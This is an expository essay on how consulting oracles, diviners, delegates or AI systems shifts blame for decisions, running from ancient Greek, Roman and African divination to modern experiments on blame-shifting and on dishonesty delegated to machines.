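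Zimm (2010), in *The Chrēsmologoi in Thucydides*, reads the passage as an attack on the voters for refusing to accept responsibility. One reason is that Thucydides describes the months before the expedition at length without mentioning the reciters, whom he surely would have mentioned if he thought they had swayed the vote. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because Thucydides tends to play down religion everywhere. An episode from 431 BCE is better support for this reading. When the Athenians were arguing over whether to march out and fight the invaders, reciters had oracles to suit both sides, and each listener heard what he was already inclined to believe. If they did the same in 415, their prophecies followed public enthusiasm, and the public later blamed the reciters for that enthusiasm.

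Thucydides reports anger at the soothsayers but does not say that anybody tried or punished them. The Athenians did censure Nicias, who had died in Sicily, but apparently not for following soothsayers' advice. According to Pausanias's *Description of Greece*, they left his name off the memorial to the dead because he had surrendered voluntarily, whereas Demosthenes had tried to kill himself.

Later writers made the eclipse central to the case against Nicias. In Thucydides' account, the army urges its generals to wait, but in Plutarch's *Nicias* (1914 edition), Nicias persuades the army to wait. Plutarch, who lived about five centuries after the event, also describes Nicias as terrified, though Thucydides does not mention fear.

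Plutarch also gives reasons to think that the omen was good and the interpretation wrong. Nicias's experienced soothsayer, Stilbides, had recently died. The historian Philochorus thought that an eclipse was an excellent sign for people trying to escape, because they need the dark. Another authority said that the usual precaution lasted three days. An ancient reader could accept all of these reasons and still believe that eclipses were signs.

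In one Roman anecdote, a commander punishes an interpreter for a false report. Roman armies took sacred chickens on campaign, and a keeper watched them feed before a battle. If they ate so eagerly that food fell from their beaks, the Romans took it as a sign that the gods approved. *More chickens* (Soldatos, 2011) quotes the story from Valerius Maximus, a Roman collector of moral stories. A keeper falsely reported a good sign before an attack on the town of Aquilonia. The consul in command found out and put him in the front line to take the gods' anger, and the first enemy spear killed him. The consul then attacked with complete confidence and captured the town.

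The keeper had seen a bad sign but reported it falsely, so the consul had in fact fought against the gods' advice, and he won. Nobody blamed him, because the offence now lay with the keeper for his false report and because people had little to complain about after a victory.

### Blaming the man who ignored the sign

Publius Claudius Pulcher also fought after a bad sign, and lost. In 249 BCE, during Rome's first war with Carthage, he commanded a fleet off Drepana in Sicily. According to the famous story, his keeper told him the chickens would not come out of their cage. Claudius had them thrown into the sea, saying that since they didn't want to eat, they could drink. The Carthaginians then captured 93 of his ships and only 30 escaped, according to the Greek historian Polybius, as cited by Dickinson College Commentaries in *Publius Claudius Defeated Near Drepana, 249 BCE*.

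*Claudia insons* (Suolahti, 1977) reconstructs how two tribunes, elected officials who could prosecute before the people, charged Claudius with treason in Rome. After a storm interrupted the trial, they had him fined 120,000 asses (bronze coins). His fellow consul had also lost a fleet and had killed himself, so Claudius was the only one left to blame. Suolahti suspects that a rival family, the Fabii, encouraged the prosecution.

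After Claudius died, his sister was punished too. In 246 BCE, caught in a crowd on her way home from the games, she said she wished her brother were alive to lose another fleet and thin out the population. Fundanius, one of the two tribunes who had pursued Claudius, now held a different office, and he and a colleague fined her 25,000 asses. Three years later he was consul.

Suolahti thinks the chickens made Claudius a better scapegoat because they explained the defeat without reflecting badly on the Roman military. If the gods had been angry with one arrogant aristocrat, Romans didn't have to consider whether the Carthaginians had better ships and captains.

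The story about the chickens may be untrue. *Quia esse nolunt, bibant* (Pierzak, 2018) reviews the evidence. Polybius, the earliest surviving author to describe the battle, reports the defeat and the heavy fine but doesn't mention birds. They first appear in philosophical works that Cicero wrote in 44 BCE, 205 years after the battle. F. W. Walbank, who wrote the standard commentary on Polybius, judged the story "more probably a later invention", and T. P. Wiseman suggested that a historian hostile to the family had made it up.

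Wiseman's best argument is that Cicero never used the story in his speeches against Clodius, a politician from the same family. Cicero spent much of the 50s BCE attacking Clodius, partly for contempt of religion, and an ancestor who drowned the sacred chickens would have helped his case. The names also look suspicious, because the other consul of 249 was called Pullus, which means "chicken", and one of the prosecuting tribunes was called Pullius. Wiseman thinks somebody supplied these names after the birds had entered the story.

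Jerzy Linderski, a specialist in Roman religious law, accepts that the incident happened and thinks Polybius left out the chickens because he regarded Roman ritual as a sham. Celia Schultz has suggested that the birds refused their food because they were seasick. Pierzak concludes that nobody can prove Claudius did not say the famous words, but that in the 50s the episode was probably not yet a stock example that every Roman audience knew.

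The size of the fine suggests that the Romans may have been punishing Claudius for the ships he lost. An ancient commentary on Cicero, quoted by Pierzak, puts the losses at 120 ships, which makes the fine exactly 1,000 asses a ship. But the same commentary says that the tribunes prosecuted him for fighting against the auspices, the signs from the birds. If Polybius had the right emphasis, the Romans blamed Claudius for losing, and later generations decided that he had lost because he ignored the auspices.

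Both Nicias, who obeyed a sign, and Claudius, who supposedly defied one, are remembered as fools. But Nicias could share the blame, because his seers had advised the delay and his soldiers had demanded it. Claudius had nobody to share it with, like any official who overrides a recommendation that turns out to have been right.

### Blaming a subordinate

In 7 BCE, the Chinese emperor made his chancellor kill himself over a report of Mars near Antares. The chancellor died because he held the highest office beneath the emperor, whom the sign threatened. He had neither interpreted the sign nor ignored it, and nobody had asked a question or made a decision that failed.

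In the Greek and Roman stories, people looked for somebody whose conduct had contributed to a disaster, even if they did so unfairly. In the Han case, a person could be blamed for their rank alone. People who believed in the sign took it to mean that something was badly wrong and that someone sufficiently important had to answer for it, but this left the emperor able to choose who.

Modern calculations show that the report Hong describes was false, but not who invented it or when. An enemy of the chancellor at court could have invented the sign to destroy him, or a historian could have added it later to explain a death that had other causes, which would have helped excuse the emperor.

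### Why the god was so rarely at fault

A consultation involves several people, and it can go wrong because of any one of them. Croesus failed to ask a follow-up question, the keeper at Aquilonia lied about what he saw, and Nicias had lost his best interpreter. People could blame one of these failures and go on using oracles, like the diviners' clients whom Hong and Henrich studied. Croesus is the only one in these stories who accuses the god himself, and Herodotus has him take it back.

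We cannot tell from these cases how often consulting an oracle protected the person who did it. Ancient authors liked stories about pride and punishment, so they may have left out many generals who followed the omens, lost a battle and came home to sympathy. To find out, a historian would need a list of defeated commanders, with the omens before each battle and what happened to each man afterwards. The surviving stories show that consulting an oracle did not always end blame, but it could still have reduced blame in most cases.

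These cases also suggest that blame was easiest to shift when the people who had made the decision also judged it. Croesus had to take his complaint to the oracle he was accusing, and Claudius faced a court in which his family's enemies had influence. In 413 the Athenian voters were judging their own decision, so they could hold the soothsayers responsible for the Sicilian expedition without having to persuade anyone else. Thucydides disagreed, but the Athenians had exiled him years earlier over a military failure.

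## How did societies check and limit their oracles?

Croesus tested the oracle at Delphi before he trusted it, and complained to it only after he lost his kingdom. Other inquirers asked the same question twice, kept diviners apart, hid their questions or controlled who could ask. Each precaution guarded against a particular way a consultation could go wrong, and most gave somebody more power over the answers.

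### Asking twice

The Azande checked their poison oracle by asking it the same question twice, with the meaning of the fowl's death reversed the second time. *Bruxaria, Oráculos e Magia entre os Azande* (Evans-Pritchard, 2005), the Portuguese edition of a study first published in 1937, gives a case of suspected adultery. The questioner tells the poison to kill the first fowl if the man is guilty. If the bird dies, he tells the poison to spare a second fowl if that answer was true. The verdict counts only if one bird dies and the other lives.

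The reversal catches a batch of poison that kills every fowl or none, since such a batch can never produce a valid verdict. But the poison might instead kill fowls at random, whatever the question.

| First fowl | Second fowl | Verdict | Chance if half of all fowls die | Chance if 90% die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dies | Lives | Guilty | 25% | 9% |
| Lives | Dies | Innocent | 25% | 9% |
| Dies | Dies | None | 25% | 81% |
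| Lives | Lives | None | 25% | 1% |

With a single test, the stronger poison would condemn 90% of the accused. With two, a valid verdict is equally likely to be "guilty" or "innocent" however strong the poison is. The Azande had found a way to remove the poison's bias, but the verdict was still as random as a fair coin toss and gave no evidence of whether the accused had committed adultery.

Asking twice helps if the oracle is right more often than chance. If each test were right 90% of the time, with independent errors, the two tests would disagree in 18 cases out of 100, and 81 of the 82 verdicts they agreed on would be right. Evans-Pritchard reports that the poison oracle's two tests disagreed in about half of cases, as they would if each were right only half the time.

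The Azande noticed when their oracle contradicted itself, and they expected it to happen. At one session a man called Bamina asked where he could live safely. The oracle indicated that he would die in his new homestead and in his old one, but not in a settlement called Ndoruma's. A second test then contradicted the answer about Ndoruma's. One man suggested that the oracle was tired, like a chief who had been hearing cases for hours. Another thought it had seen a misfortune short of death and was trying to warn Bamina. In other cases people blamed witchcraft or a broken taboo, so a contradiction became further evidence of the forces the oracle was supposed to detect.

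Even a random oracle was fair only if both birds were treated the same way. Evans-Pritchard noticed that the Azande sometimes gave fewer doses in the second test to save expensive poison. If this cut the chance of death from 60% in the first test to 40% in the second, a random oracle would find the accused guilty 36% of the time (the first bird dies and the second survives, 0.6 × 0.6) and innocent 16% of the time (the first survives and the second dies, 0.4 × 0.4). More than two-thirds of valid verdicts would then go against the accused, even if nobody intended to cheat.

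The Azande also tested suspect batches of poison with a question whose answer they already knew. They might tell the poison to kill a fowl if the speaker was going to spear the moon that day. If the fowl died, they concluded that the poison was corrupt. The check was sensible, but a poison that killed at random would pass it half the time, and people used it to judge a single batch rather than the whole method.

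Fraud was a separate worry. Evans-Pritchard doubted that operators manipulated the doses, because they worked in front of the interested parties and were usually boys of about 12 to 16 with little at stake. It was easier to skip the consultation, kill a fowl and present its wing as proof of a verdict. An elder who carried out an official test therefore normally took two or three witnesses, and a man who thought the test unfair could appeal to the king's oracle.

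These rules favoured people who already had authority. Poison and fowls cost money, so young men had to ask their elders to consult for them, and the elders could ask the oracle about a young man in an adultery case. Custom excluded women almost entirely. Zeitlyn points out in *Spiders In and Out of Court* that only the king and princes could see how badly the verdicts conflicted. One family might learn that witchcraft had killed a relative, while another learned that its own vengeance magic had killed that person for being a witch. The king and princes knew both findings and did not discuss them.

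### Asking people with no stake

The Mambila of Cameroon, whom Zeitlyn studied, treated a finding of witchcraft as authoritative only if it came from two respected diviners with no personal involvement. Repeating a question to the same diviner does not help much if that diviner has a grudge.

Mambila diviners use a spider or, more often, a land crab. The diviner covers its burrow with a broken pot, puts a stick on one side of the hole and a stone on the other to represent two possible answers, and lays marked leaf cards over the entrance. After ten or fifteen minutes, the diviner looks at where the animal has pushed the cards. Diviners often run several pots at once to check that the answers are consistent.

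Consulting two outside diviners can keep a family quarrel from influencing the verdict, but it can't correct a mistake that everybody shares. Both diviners believed that witches cause illness and that crabs can identify them. Cameroonian law made witchcraft punishable by prison, and the diviners testified for the prosecution. Courts imposed sentences of six months to ten years, and several people from the village where Zeitlyn worked spent more than a year in custody before being acquitted. The village chief decided which cases to send on but did not practise divination himself. Zeitlyn thinks this distance made the chief's judgments look more neutral and so increased his authority.

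Where diviners were plentiful, clients could get a second opinion, as the Yi did with their egg-yolk readings. Hong and Henrich's *Instrumentality, Empiricism, and Rationality in Nuosu Divination* cites earlier estimates that more than a tenth of all men in Meigu county, a Yi area, were ritual specialists called bimo. (The Nuosu are the largest branch of the Yi.) Many diviners there admitted that they relied partly on intuition when they read the bubbles, which gave clients good reason to try someone else.

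The Assyrian king Sennacherib supposedly went further by dividing his diviners, who read the entrails of sheep, into groups that could not approach or speak to one another. His father, Sargon II, had died in battle in 705 BCE, and the body never came home for burial. In a cuneiform text written in Sennacherib's name, the king wants to know what sin had caused this. He asks whether Sargon had honoured the gods of Assyria too far above those of Babylonia, and every group answers yes.

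Separation stops diviners from copying each other. If three groups answered yes or no at random, they would all agree only one time in four, so unanimity would be some evidence that they weren't guessing. But courtiers who know which answer the king wants can agree without communicating. It is also uncertain which king wanted this answer. Sennacherib had sacked Babylon, and many Assyriologists think a scribe composed the text under his son Esarhaddon, who was rebuilding the city. If so, the story of the separated diviners made Esarhaddon's policy appear to have the approval of his dead father as well as the gods.

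### Hiding the question

In 352/1 BCE the Athenians designed a consultation in which no human being could favour either answer. They were deciding what to do with sacred land on the border with Megara that belonged to the goddesses of Eleusis. People had begun to farm parts of it. The city could lease out those parts and spend the rent on the sanctuary, or leave them uncultivated. An inscription preserves the procedure:

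1. An official wrote the two options on two matching pieces of tin.
2. In front of the assembly, the chairman rolled them up, wrapped them in wool and dropped them into a bronze jar.
3. He shook the jar, drew the pieces out, and put one in a gold jar and the other in a silver jar.
4. Officials closed both jars with the public seal. Any citizen could add a seal of his own, and the jars went up to the Acropolis.
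5. Three delegates travelled to Delphi and asked only whether Athens should follow the writing in the gold jar or the silver one.

They took this trouble in the fourth century partly because the Phocians, who were allies of Athens, had seized Delphi a few years earlier, and the Megarians could easily have dismissed an ordinary answer as a favour. With the jars, bribing the priestess to say "gold" would not have determined the policy, because each option had a one-in-two chance of being in the gold jar. Athenian historians recorded that the god's answer was to leave the land alone.

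The drawback was that nobody at Delphi could contribute knowledge or suggest a third option, such as a settlement with Megara. Unless Apollo could see into the jars, the Athenians had left the decision to chance. But the assembly had set the options itself, and it gave up only the choice between two policies that it was already prepared to accept.

### Testing the oracle first

Herodotus writes that Croesus tested seven oracles, six Greek and one in Libya, to learn which deserved his trust. He sent messengers from his capital, Sardis, and told them to ask each oracle, on the hundredth day after leaving, what the king was doing at that moment. That day Croesus boiled a tortoise and a lamb together in a bronze cauldron with a bronze lid. The priestess at Delphi answered in verse that she could smell tortoise and lamb cooking in bronze. Croesus accepted her answer and the one from the oracle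 of Amphiaraus, though Herodotus could not find out what the second answer was.

This test had real merits because Croesus knew the answer, the oracles had no obvious way to find it out, and nobody would guess it. If he had asked a yes-or-no question, three or four of the seven oracles would probably have passed by luck. The Mambila have learners test the crab with questions such as "Will I eat maize porridge today?", which is a much weaker test. In a household that eats porridge most days, a crab that always moves the cards towards "yes" will look reliable.

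Croesus tested whether an oracle could detect what unusual meal he was preparing, then relied on it for a war. Success at the first task is poor evidence about the second, especially after only one trial, and the test didn't show whether he would understand the oracle's answers. We should also ask where the story came from, because it makes Delphi look superb. In Herodotus's account, Croesus responded with enormous gifts, including a lion of refined gold, and the Delphians gave the Lydians the right to consult the oracle ahead of others. A source can profit from passing a public test, which gives it good reason to keep telling people about the test.

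Some people test a diviner hoping the diviner will fail. Zeitlyn (2021), in *Divination and Ontologies*, mentions that cynics and evangelists may use divination to show their relatives that it is false.

### Questions the gods should not have to answer

Socrates wanted to limit what people asked oracles. In the *Memorabilia*, Xenophon reports Socrates' view that the gods have left some matters for people to learn and kept others for themselves. Socrates thought it was mad to ask an oracle whether to hire a driver who could drive or one who couldn't, and wrong to ask for anything a person could find out by counting, measuring or weighing. People should instead ask the gods about what they could not learn for themselves. For example, a builder can learn to build a house well but cannot know who will live in it, and a general can learn his trade but cannot know whether it will do him good to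 lead.

The rule strengthens people who have relevant skills. Under it, a shipowner who needs a helmsman should listen to sailors, not to a priest. But it still leaves the largest decisions to the oracle, such as whether Xenophon should join Cyrus. It is also hard to apply when a choice involves both something experts can judge and something nobody can know. Seamen can judge how fast a fleet can leave harbour, but nobody can be sure whether leaving will turn out for the best, and an anxious inquirer can always frame the question in the second way.

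Xenophon had a motive for presenting Socrates like this. He was defending him against the charge of not recognizing the city's gods, and it helped to show that Socrates sent his friends to oracles about their biggest decisions, which an atheist would be unlikely to do.

The Athenians sometimes divided public business in a similar way. *State and Religion in Athenian Inscriptions* describes a decree from no later than about 435 BCE that required offerings of grain at Eleusis and cited both custom and a Delphic oracle as its grounds. The board that drafted the decree set the proportion of the harvest to be given and the arrangements for collecting it.

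### Arguing about what the answer meant

As the Persians prepared to invade Greece in 480 BCE, Athens sent delegates to consult the oracle at Delphi. The oracle told them to flee to the ends of the earth. A prominent Delphian advised them to go back as suppliants, and they told the god they would stay until they died unless they got a better answer. The oracle then promised that a "wooden wall" would survive, and ended by saying that "divine Salamis", an island near Athens, would destroy the children of women.

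The delegates wrote this down and took it home, where the assembly argued about it. Herodotus reports that some older men thought the wall meant the Acropolis, which once had a thorn hedge around it. Others thought it meant the fleet. The professional interpreters of oracles took the last lines as a prediction of defeat at Salamis and advised the Athenians to abandon their country without a fight. Themistocles, a politician who had earlier persuaded the city to build warships with silver from its mines, disagreed. He argued that the verse would have called Salamis cruel, not divine, if the god had meant that Athenians would die there. The assembly preferred his reading. Athens fought at sea and won, while the Persians killed a small group who had barricaded themselves on the Acropolis with planks.

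Open debate broke the interpreters' monopoly, and in this case it probably saved the city. The argument about one adjective was weak, but the voters could also consider how many ships they had and whether they could hold the land. However, debate gave the advantage to the best speaker, so the best reading was not guaranteed to win, and Themistocles had been committed to a naval policy long before he saw the oracle. Herodotus also wrote decades after the victory, when everyone knew which reading had turned out well.

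### Deciding who may ask

Rome kept its most important prophecies, the Sibylline Books, under guard in the temple of Jupiter. A board of priests could consult these Greek verses only when the Senate ordered it, usually after a disaster or an alarming sign. The priests reported what they found, and the Senate decided what to do and whether the public could hear the words.

The Senate's control over the Sibylline Books broke down in 56 BCE. Ptolemy XII, the exiled king of Egypt, wanted a Roman army to restore him to his throne, and Pompey's supporters wanted Pompey to command it. After lightning struck a statue of Jupiter, the priests consulted the books and found a warning that Rome should not refuse friendship to a king of Egypt who asked for help, but should not help him "with any multitude". The historian Cassius Dio writes that a tribune, Gaius Cato, made the priests reveal the verse to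 the people before the Senate had authorized it, so senators could no longer quietly suppress it.

Cicero, who was involved in the dispute, called the religious objection a pretext, telling a friend that the Senate supported it out of ill will and disgust at the king's bribes rather than piety. The verse stopped the Senate from sending an army. Control of the books gave the Senate a way to delay a powerful man without openly opposing him, but the delay ended in 55 BCE, when the governor of Syria ignored the verse, marched his army into Egypt and restored Ptolemy.

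Augustus took much more personal control of prophecy. According to his biographer Suetonius, he burned more than 2,000 circulating prophetic writings, kept a selection of the Sibylline verses, and stored them in the temple of Apollo beside his house. Dio reports that in 11 CE Augustus also banned diviners from seeing clients alone and from predicting anyone's death, even with witnesses present. A rule against private sessions protects clients from fraud, but it also makes it harder for an ambitious senator to ask when the emperor will die. Augustus published his own horoscope at about the same time, perhaps to show that he had nothing to fear from it.

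The rulers of the Bamoun kingdom in Cameroon also feared that spider divination would reveal the truth about their health, which was a state secret. Zeitlyn quotes two of their old laws. Under one, if a client reported a diviner's assurance that an important man would recover and the man then died, the client was put to death. The other reads, in full, "Those who consult the spider die." King Njoya repealed both laws in the early twentieth century, when an alliance with the Germans had given him some protection from rivals for the throne.

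## Does handing a choice to an adviser or a machine reduce responsibility and blame?

Ancient writers recorded who was blamed after a consultation, but they could not know how much blame the same person would have received for making the same decision alone. Experimenters can compare the two by having people make a selfish choice themselves or leave it to somebody else, and then measuring how much others will pay to punish them. In such experiments, leaving the choice to another person has cut punishment by more than half. Following advice has cut it by about a fifth, whether a human or an AI wrote the advice. The evidence on how responsible people themselves feel is weaker and more mixed.

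### Letting someone else be unfair

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, divided students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each group 20 points to share, each worth about $2.40. The fair division gave everyone 5 points, while the unfair one gave 9 each to a decision-maker and a potential delegate and 1 each to two receivers. The decision-maker could pick either division or pass the choice to the delegate, who could not refuse it. One receiver could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the other players. Receivers said in advance what they would do in every case.

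Decision-makers who chose the unfair division themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When they delegated and the delegate chose it, they lost only 1.31 and the delegate lost 3.96. Their combined loss was about 5 points either way, so delegation shifted punishment to the delegate without reducing the total.

The decision-makers seem to have expected this. The share who delegated was 17% when receivers could not punish and 56% when they could. Decision-makers who delegated earned 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for those who chose fairly and 4.73 for those who chose unfairly. In a version with ten rounds, the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second. Receivers had ample time to see what was happening, but they did not become harsher towards people who delegated.

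Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern by how much each person's action raised the probability of the unfair outcome. We can calculate this from the players' choices if we assume the receivers predicted them correctly. Before anyone acted, the chance of an unfair division was about 39%, because 17% of decision-makers chose it themselves and 56% delegated to people who chose it 40% of the time (0.17 + 0.56 × 0.40). Delegating therefore raised the chance from 39% to 40%, and the delegate's choice raised it from 40% to 100%. By this measure, the decision-maker who delegated bears about 2% of the responsibility.

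The receivers were less forgiving and assigned the decision-maker 1.31 points, a quarter of the punishment. They may have blamed decision-makers for passing up a guaranteed fair division.

A delegate can attract blame without having the power to prevent the harm. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) describes an experiment in which the delegate could choose only between two unfair divisions. Decision-makers who delegated were still punished less than those who acted directly, and the delegate was punished more than if the decision-maker had chosen. A delegate who only started a random draw between the two divisions did not receive this extra punishment. Boyer's account of divination would predict the same for a diviner who throws shells.

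Delegating only the announcement of a decision can increase punishment for the decision-maker. In Garofalo and Rott's experiment in *Shifting blame?*, either the decision-maker or a spokesperson told people how money had been divided. When a spokesperson announced an unfair division, people punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the news.

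### Leaving it to chance

Bartling and Fischbacher also let some decision-makers hand the choice to a computerized die, which picked the unfair division 40% of the time. When it did, the decision-maker lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for choosing the unfair division directly. Using the die reduced the punishment, but much less than delegating to a person did. Receivers couldn't usefully punish a die, and most of the punishment stayed with the decision-maker.

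The decision-maker's loss depended heavily on how the die landed. When it picked the fair division, the decision-maker lost only 0.56 points, despite having taken the same gamble with other people's money.

In Levitt's coin-toss experiment, visitors to a website chose a question about their own lives, such as whether to quit their job, and received an instruction based on a simulated coin toss. Levitt collected 22,511 usable tosses and surveyed people two and six months later. At two months, those instructed to make a change were about 25 percentage points more likely to report making one than those instructed not to. The effect on important questions, such as jobs and relationships, was about a third as large as on lesser ones, such as diets.

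The true effects are probably smaller. Participants had come to the site because they were stuck and willing to toss a coin, and those who obeyed the coin were also more likely to answer the survey. Levitt could check this because some participants had named a friend or relative who also reported what the participant did. According to these reports, about 86% of those who followed the coin completed the two-month survey, compared with 80% of those who didn't.

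The coin toss in Levitt's study clearly influenced some decisions, but we don't know whether it made anyone feel less responsible for them. On important questions, people whose coin toss came up for change were happier six months later than those whose toss came up against it. Relief at leaving the decision to a coin can't explain this difference, because both groups tossed one. To test for relief, Levitt would have needed a third group that decided without a coin, and a question about whose decision it had been.

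About 56% of people chose "best two out of three" over a single toss, which suggests that they wanted the coin's answer to have some authority. With a fair coin the odds are the same either way, but best of three may have felt more like a proper verdict, as three matching throws of the divining blocks do for worshippers in Taiwan.

### Why people hand over choices

People who want to avoid blame for a choice seem to prefer handing it to another person over flipping a coin. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people 'pass the buck'* reports on experiments that Mary Steffel and two collaborators published in 2016. People were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice, such as a hotel or a meal, when they were making it for someone else. They wanted to avoid feeling responsible or being blamed. They did not put off the choice or flip a coin for that reason,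 and they delegated only to someone who could take over the responsibility.

People also hand over choices that affect only themselves. In *Delegating Decisions*, Steffel and Williams report eight experiments in which people delegated difficult choices regardless of whether the choice was important or the other person knew more about it. They distinguish regret from disappointment. If my hotel turns out to be noisy, I will be disappointed whoever picked it, but I will regret the choice only if I made it. Expecting regret led people directly to delegate, while expecting disappointment did not. People who wanted a better outcome would have looked for an expert, so their indifference to expertise supports the view that they delegated to avoid being the one who chose.

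The evidence that people take advice for this reason is older and less direct. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, trained people to different levels on a judgment task, then stopped giving them feedback and offered them advice. Even experienced participants took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help entirely. Participants also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, which *Taking advice* explains as a way of sharing responsibility when a mistake would be serious. But people also have more reason to be accurate in those cases, which could equally explain the extra advice.

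An AI system may be a poor choice for somebody who wants to share responsibility. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* cites research in which experienced managers who wanted to do this preferred human advisers to algorithms. This preference fits Steffel's finding, since an algorithm cannot lose its job or apologize.

In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience in the early 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. In the best-known version, 26 of the 40 participants continued to the highest voltage. Milgram thought they had entered an "agentic state", in which people see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible for what they do. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead that participants continued because they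 identified with the experimenter and believed in the scientific work. They point out that the instruction most like an order, which told participants they had no choice but to go on, was the least effective. If they are right, people can do harm at someone else's request and still see it as their own doing, because they think it worthwhile.

### Following advice from an AI

Advice leaves the final choice with the person who receives it, and protects them less from blame than delegation does. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read advice recommending one of the options, written by a person or by OpenAI's GPT-4. Then 633 American evaluators could each spend up to 20 of their own points to punish a decision-maker, who lost three points for each point spent.

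Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing selfish decision-makers who had received no advice, 4.35 points if a human had advised the selfish choice, and 4.33 if an AI had. Either kind of advice reduced the punishment by about 20%. Evaluators knew who or what had written the advice and which option it recommended, but they did not see the text, so the experiment does not show whether especially persuasive advice would have reduced punishment further.

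Asking for advice was also risky. Selfish decision-makers who had ignored advice to be generous received more punishment (6.21 points if the advice came from a human, 6.03 if it came from an AI) than those who had no advice. Someone who plans to act selfishly and wants an excuse is better off not asking unless they can predict the answer. Claudius Pulcher reportedly faced this problem when he consulted the sacred chickens and got a bad omen.

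Evaluators also seem to have disliked the mere act of ignoring advice. They spent slightly more on punishing generous decision-makers who had rejected a human's selfish advice than on punishing generous ones who had received no advice (2.24 points versus 1.92), even though rejecting the advice had helped the charity.

### When a machine makes the mistake

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, studied delegation in a task where harm came from error rather than selfishness. At a German university, 149 participants solved logic puzzles. Each then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's payment. The delegate was a person for some participants and an algorithm for others. The researchers had programmed the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The affected participant could raise or lower the delegator's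 pay by up to 4 euros.

On average, participants rewarded people even after a failure. When the delegate was human, they gave 7.29 units to people who had failed by themselves and 8.26 to people whose delegate had failed, which is no clear difference. When the delegate was a machine, they gave 8.53 and 12.96 units respectively, a statistically significant difference. Feier and colleagues conclude that people may be able to avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines.

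This conclusion is weaker than it looks because it depends on blame falling more with a machine than with a human, and the researchers tested for a reduction with each kind of delegate separately. Blame fell by 4.43 units with a machine and 0.97 with a human. A rough calculation from their published figures suggests that if both delegates reduced blame equally, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in five. Participants also showed no clear preference for the machine, despite its supposed advantage. They delegated to it in 56% of cases and to the human in 46%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

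Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, gave participants short written scenarios about a driver whose car had an AI warning system and asked them to rate responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. When there was a crash, participants rated the driver 28 points lower if the AI had been switched on than if it had been off, and rated the AI 47 points higher, even though they described it as a tool. It made no difference whether the AI spoke to the driver or vibrated the steering wheel.

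In a second study, 194 people read about a warning system without AI. They did not hold the system more responsible when it was switched on, so the AI label clearly affected how people judged the device. It is less clear that the label helped the driver. Ratings of the driver fell by 28 points in the first study and 17 in the second. The researchers' main analysis could not distinguish the 17-point fall from zero, but it is also hard to distinguish from the 28-point fall. People may judge a driver a little less harshly when the car has any kind of warning system.

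The ratings also show that people do not divide up a fixed amount of responsibility. When the driver avoided a crash, the AI's rating was 137 points higher with the AI on than with it off, while the driver's was only 43 points lower. So we can't infer that a user has escaped blame just because people say the AI is responsible.

A newer experiment, reported in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (2026), shows a similar pattern. In it, 300 adults read about a legal decision with low, moderate or high AI involvement. As AI involvement increased, their average rating of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 3.22 to 4.76. But the scenarios with more AI involvement also gave the human less authority over the result. Readers might have rated the human's responsibility just as low if a senior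 colleague had taken over that authority.

### Feeling less responsible

People do not seem to feel less responsible when they decide with a machine than when they decide with another person. In a 2019 experiment by Christina Strobel and Oliver Kirchkamp, summarized by Feier and colleagues, players divided money together with either a person or a computer, and their feelings of guilt and responsibility did not differ significantly between the two. The same was true of advice in *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), where people rolled a die in private and reported the result for money, some of them after reading advice from a human or an AI. Advice to be dishonest led people to lie more, and they felt they shared responsibility with their adviser to the same degree whether it was a human or an AI.

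These results compare two kinds of partner, so involving either one could still affect how responsible people feel. In *Don't blame me*, people felt less responsible for a crash when an AI system had left them only one possible action. It would have been strange if they had felt fully responsible, because unlike people who receive advice, they could not have done anything else.

Some of the conflict may also come from measuring different feelings. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) distinguishes the instinctive sense of having caused something from the judgment that one caused it. In its experiments, people had no instinctive sense of control over the results of commands they gave to a computer. Someone may therefore tell a researcher that they were responsible for what the computer did without having felt responsible at the time. The instinctive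 feeling might affect behavior more, because people usually decide whether to act before anyone asks them to reflect on it.

### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people become less honest when they delegate to a machine. In the first experiment, 597 Americans watched ten die rolls and earned one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. Some reported the rolls themselves. The others had to let a simple program report for them, and the researchers varied how those participants instructed it.

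| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each roll | About 95% |
| A program following rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Picked one of three sets of example reports, only one of them honest | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

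Köbis and colleagues think that people avoid lying partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. Writing the rule "if the roll is 2, report 6" means spelling out a lie, whereas somebody who turns a dial towards profit can tell themselves that the program worked out the rest.

The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect. The dial had seven settings, and the researchers counted only one as honest, so someone choosing at random would have counted as honest only 14% of the time. The pattern was the same for the total reported, but the other six settings all raised that total. The rule-based program is better evidence, because participants could easily have told it to report every roll correctly, and a quarter of them didn't.

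A second experiment, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. The researchers expected more of them to do so when the program used examples or a goal, because these offered better cover for cheating. About half delegated, regardless of the kind of program. Those who delegated were about as dishonest as people in the first experiment. People seem not to have delegated in order to get an excuse to cheat, though many used the excuse when they had it.

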